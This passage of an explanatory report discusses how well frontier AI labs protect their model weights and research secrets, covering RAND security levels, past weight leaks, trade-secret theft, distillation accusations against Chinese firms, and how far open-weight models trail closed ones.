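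AI companies have probably been slow to protect their models more because they lacked motive than because they lacked knowledge. Ladish thought the desire to protect their property might take companies to security level 3 or even level 4. He guessed that level 5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that paid for it alone would fall behind its competitors, while much of the benefit would go to the rest of the world. He favoured a partnership with government to solve this, though he saw risks in that too.

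RAND researcher Sella Nevo told VentureBeat it was "eminently plausible" that frontier models would have significant national security importance within two years. The European AI Act requires developers to protect models against theft, but it doesn't specify that they must be able to stop a state from stealing them.

### Where the companies stand

In early 2024, Ladish guessed that most labs were between levels 2 and 3, which would make them fairly safe from opportunists but not from a skilled criminal group. In a later talk, *Security*, Thiergart placed the typical lab slightly higher, finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few labs starting on level 4. Both estimates come from specialists who know people inside the companies. Thiergart noted that the companies do not publicly state their levels.

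The security information that leading AI labs publish is hard to compare. In May 2025, when Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4, it described security meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but did not claim it could stop a government that singled it out. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends one of RAND's security levels for each dangerous ability a model might acquire, but outsiders can't tell from a recommendation what security the company has installed. No leading lab has published an independent test confirming that it has reached a given RAND level.

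Publishing every detail of a company's defences would help attackers, but a regulator or an agreed inspector could check the details in private and publish only the security level. RAND created the scale partly so that companies and policymakers could discuss security in the same terms. So far, the companies have used it more to set goals than to report results.

The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026, two years after RAND's report and seven after Zabel and Muehlhauser's warning. It turns RAND's definition of level 5, the highest level, into requirements for AI data centres, which have to stay productive and change often. A company can't finish building to a standard that is still in its first draft, so it is very unlikely that any lab had reached level 5 by December 2026. Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run for security reasons suggests that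 companies take the matter more seriously than they did.

### Known leaks and thefts

The best-known leak of model weights, that of Meta's LLaMA, involved no break-in. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the language model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights where anyone could download them. RAND counts this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. It mentions a second, arguable case from January 2024, when a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's CEO blamed an employee of a customer that had early access.

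Both leaks came from people outside the company who had received a copy legitimately, so better defences around the developer's own computers would not have prevented them. The damage was small because the leaked weights couldn't do much harm. Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, that July. The leaks still support the rule that a company should keep as few copies as possible.

Thieves have had more success with other secrets. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. Also in 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two firms in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).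 The files concerned Google's chips and data centres, which would help a company train its own models.

No theft of the weights of a leading closed model, such as GPT or Claude, is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. A government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, since the owner might fix the vulnerability if it found out.

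Guarding only the weights also leaves the companies' knowledge unprotected. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's approach to the methods and design knowledge that make models better. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can pass on an important idea in a short conversation. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the knowledge so that few people see all of it.

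At the highest levels of security, companies might have to vet their staff intensively, move research to isolated buildings, and restrict travel, remote work and communication. Some of these steps could need government support and years of preparation. They would also make outside scrutiny harder, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report already have.

A thief with plenty of chips may gain more from learning how a model was built than from stealing its weights. Stolen weights become outdated as the owner trains new models, but someone who understands the methods can keep building new ones too. The weights matter far more to a criminal group or a small state that could never afford to train a model.

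### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy much of what a model can do without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The technique is common and often legitimate, for instance when a company makes a smaller version of its own model. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing systems.

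On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say it has made their development much faster and cheaper. They also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring such data.

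Companies had made similar accusations before. Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, according to Just Security, and Google later reported that attempts on its Gemini models had increased. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations and said Beijing "attaches great importance" to intellectual property, according to TechRadar.

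Several American companies separately reported distillation, which is good evidence that it took place, though all of them compete with the firms they accuse. It is less clear how much it contributed. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The agencies' account lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1. DeepSeek's later updates may explain this discrepancy.

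Distillation weakens the case for costly security. A company could spend a third of its budget on guarding the weights while its competitors trained their models on the answers it sells. The NSA, CISA and FBI want AI companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altered answers could mislead honest customers whom a company wrongly suspects. No defence can be complete, because a model that gives useful answers to the public also gives them to competitors.

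Distillation is still less useful than theft. The copier needs a capable model to start with and enough compute to train it, and gets only the behaviour that its questions brought out. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models might not keep their abilities over time, according to Axios. That may be partly wishful, but a copier who depends on another company's answers does have to wait for each new model to go on sale. Distillation also takes months of work that a thief can skip, and is of little use to criminals who want a ready-made model.

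### A lead of three months

Anyone can already download models that are not far behind the best. On 3 December 2026, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured how long open-weight models had taken to match closed models' earlier scores. He put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. If those figures hold, anything dangerous that a publicly released closed model can do in December will be available to everyone by about March, so stealing that model would give a thief a lead of only about three months.

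Other measurements make the lead longer:

| Source | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | The best open-weight model in December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | An index of many benchmarks, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

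Epoch AI found that the average gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October it separately estimated the gap in cybersecurity, one of the abilities that worry governments most, at six to seven months. The difference between the last two rows matters most. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) distinguishes tests with public questions from tests that their owners keep secret. Developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident, and the open-weight models do noticeably worse on questions they can't have seen. The gap in real ability is therefore probably longer than three months.

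Even a short lead can matter a good deal when progress is this fast. METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model 93 days ahead can do tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one eight to ten months ahead can do tasks roughly five to seven times as long. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model might use such a lead to warn the people at risk and help them prepare, but it would lose that time if the model were stolen.

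The size of the lead also depends on distillation. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of the model that Raschka found to be closest behind. If American companies stopped such copying, open-weight models might fall further behind, and stolen weights would become more valuable. Companies that now publish their weights can also stop at any time. The current lead is therefore a poor reason to forgo security that takes five years to build.

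RAND lists the availability of similar models elsewhere among the things a company should consider when choosing a security level, and it never argued that every model needs the highest one. Level 3 may well be enough for a model that companies already sell and that others will soon match, because a state that could steal it with enough effort has easier ways to get something nearly as good.

Outsiders can't distil the models that companies keep for themselves, because they can't query them. Raschka's 93-day gap is measured against the best public models, not the stronger ones that Anthropic and OpenAI employees were arguing about in November. Keeping those models internal protects the public from misuse by customers, but it also makes theft the only quick way for a rival to get one, and the stolen model would be able to do much of an AI company's research. Lifland and colleagues expect AI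 to be able to replace such a company's whole research staff in 2027. On RAND's estimate, a company that began work on level 5 in 2024 would then still have two years to go.
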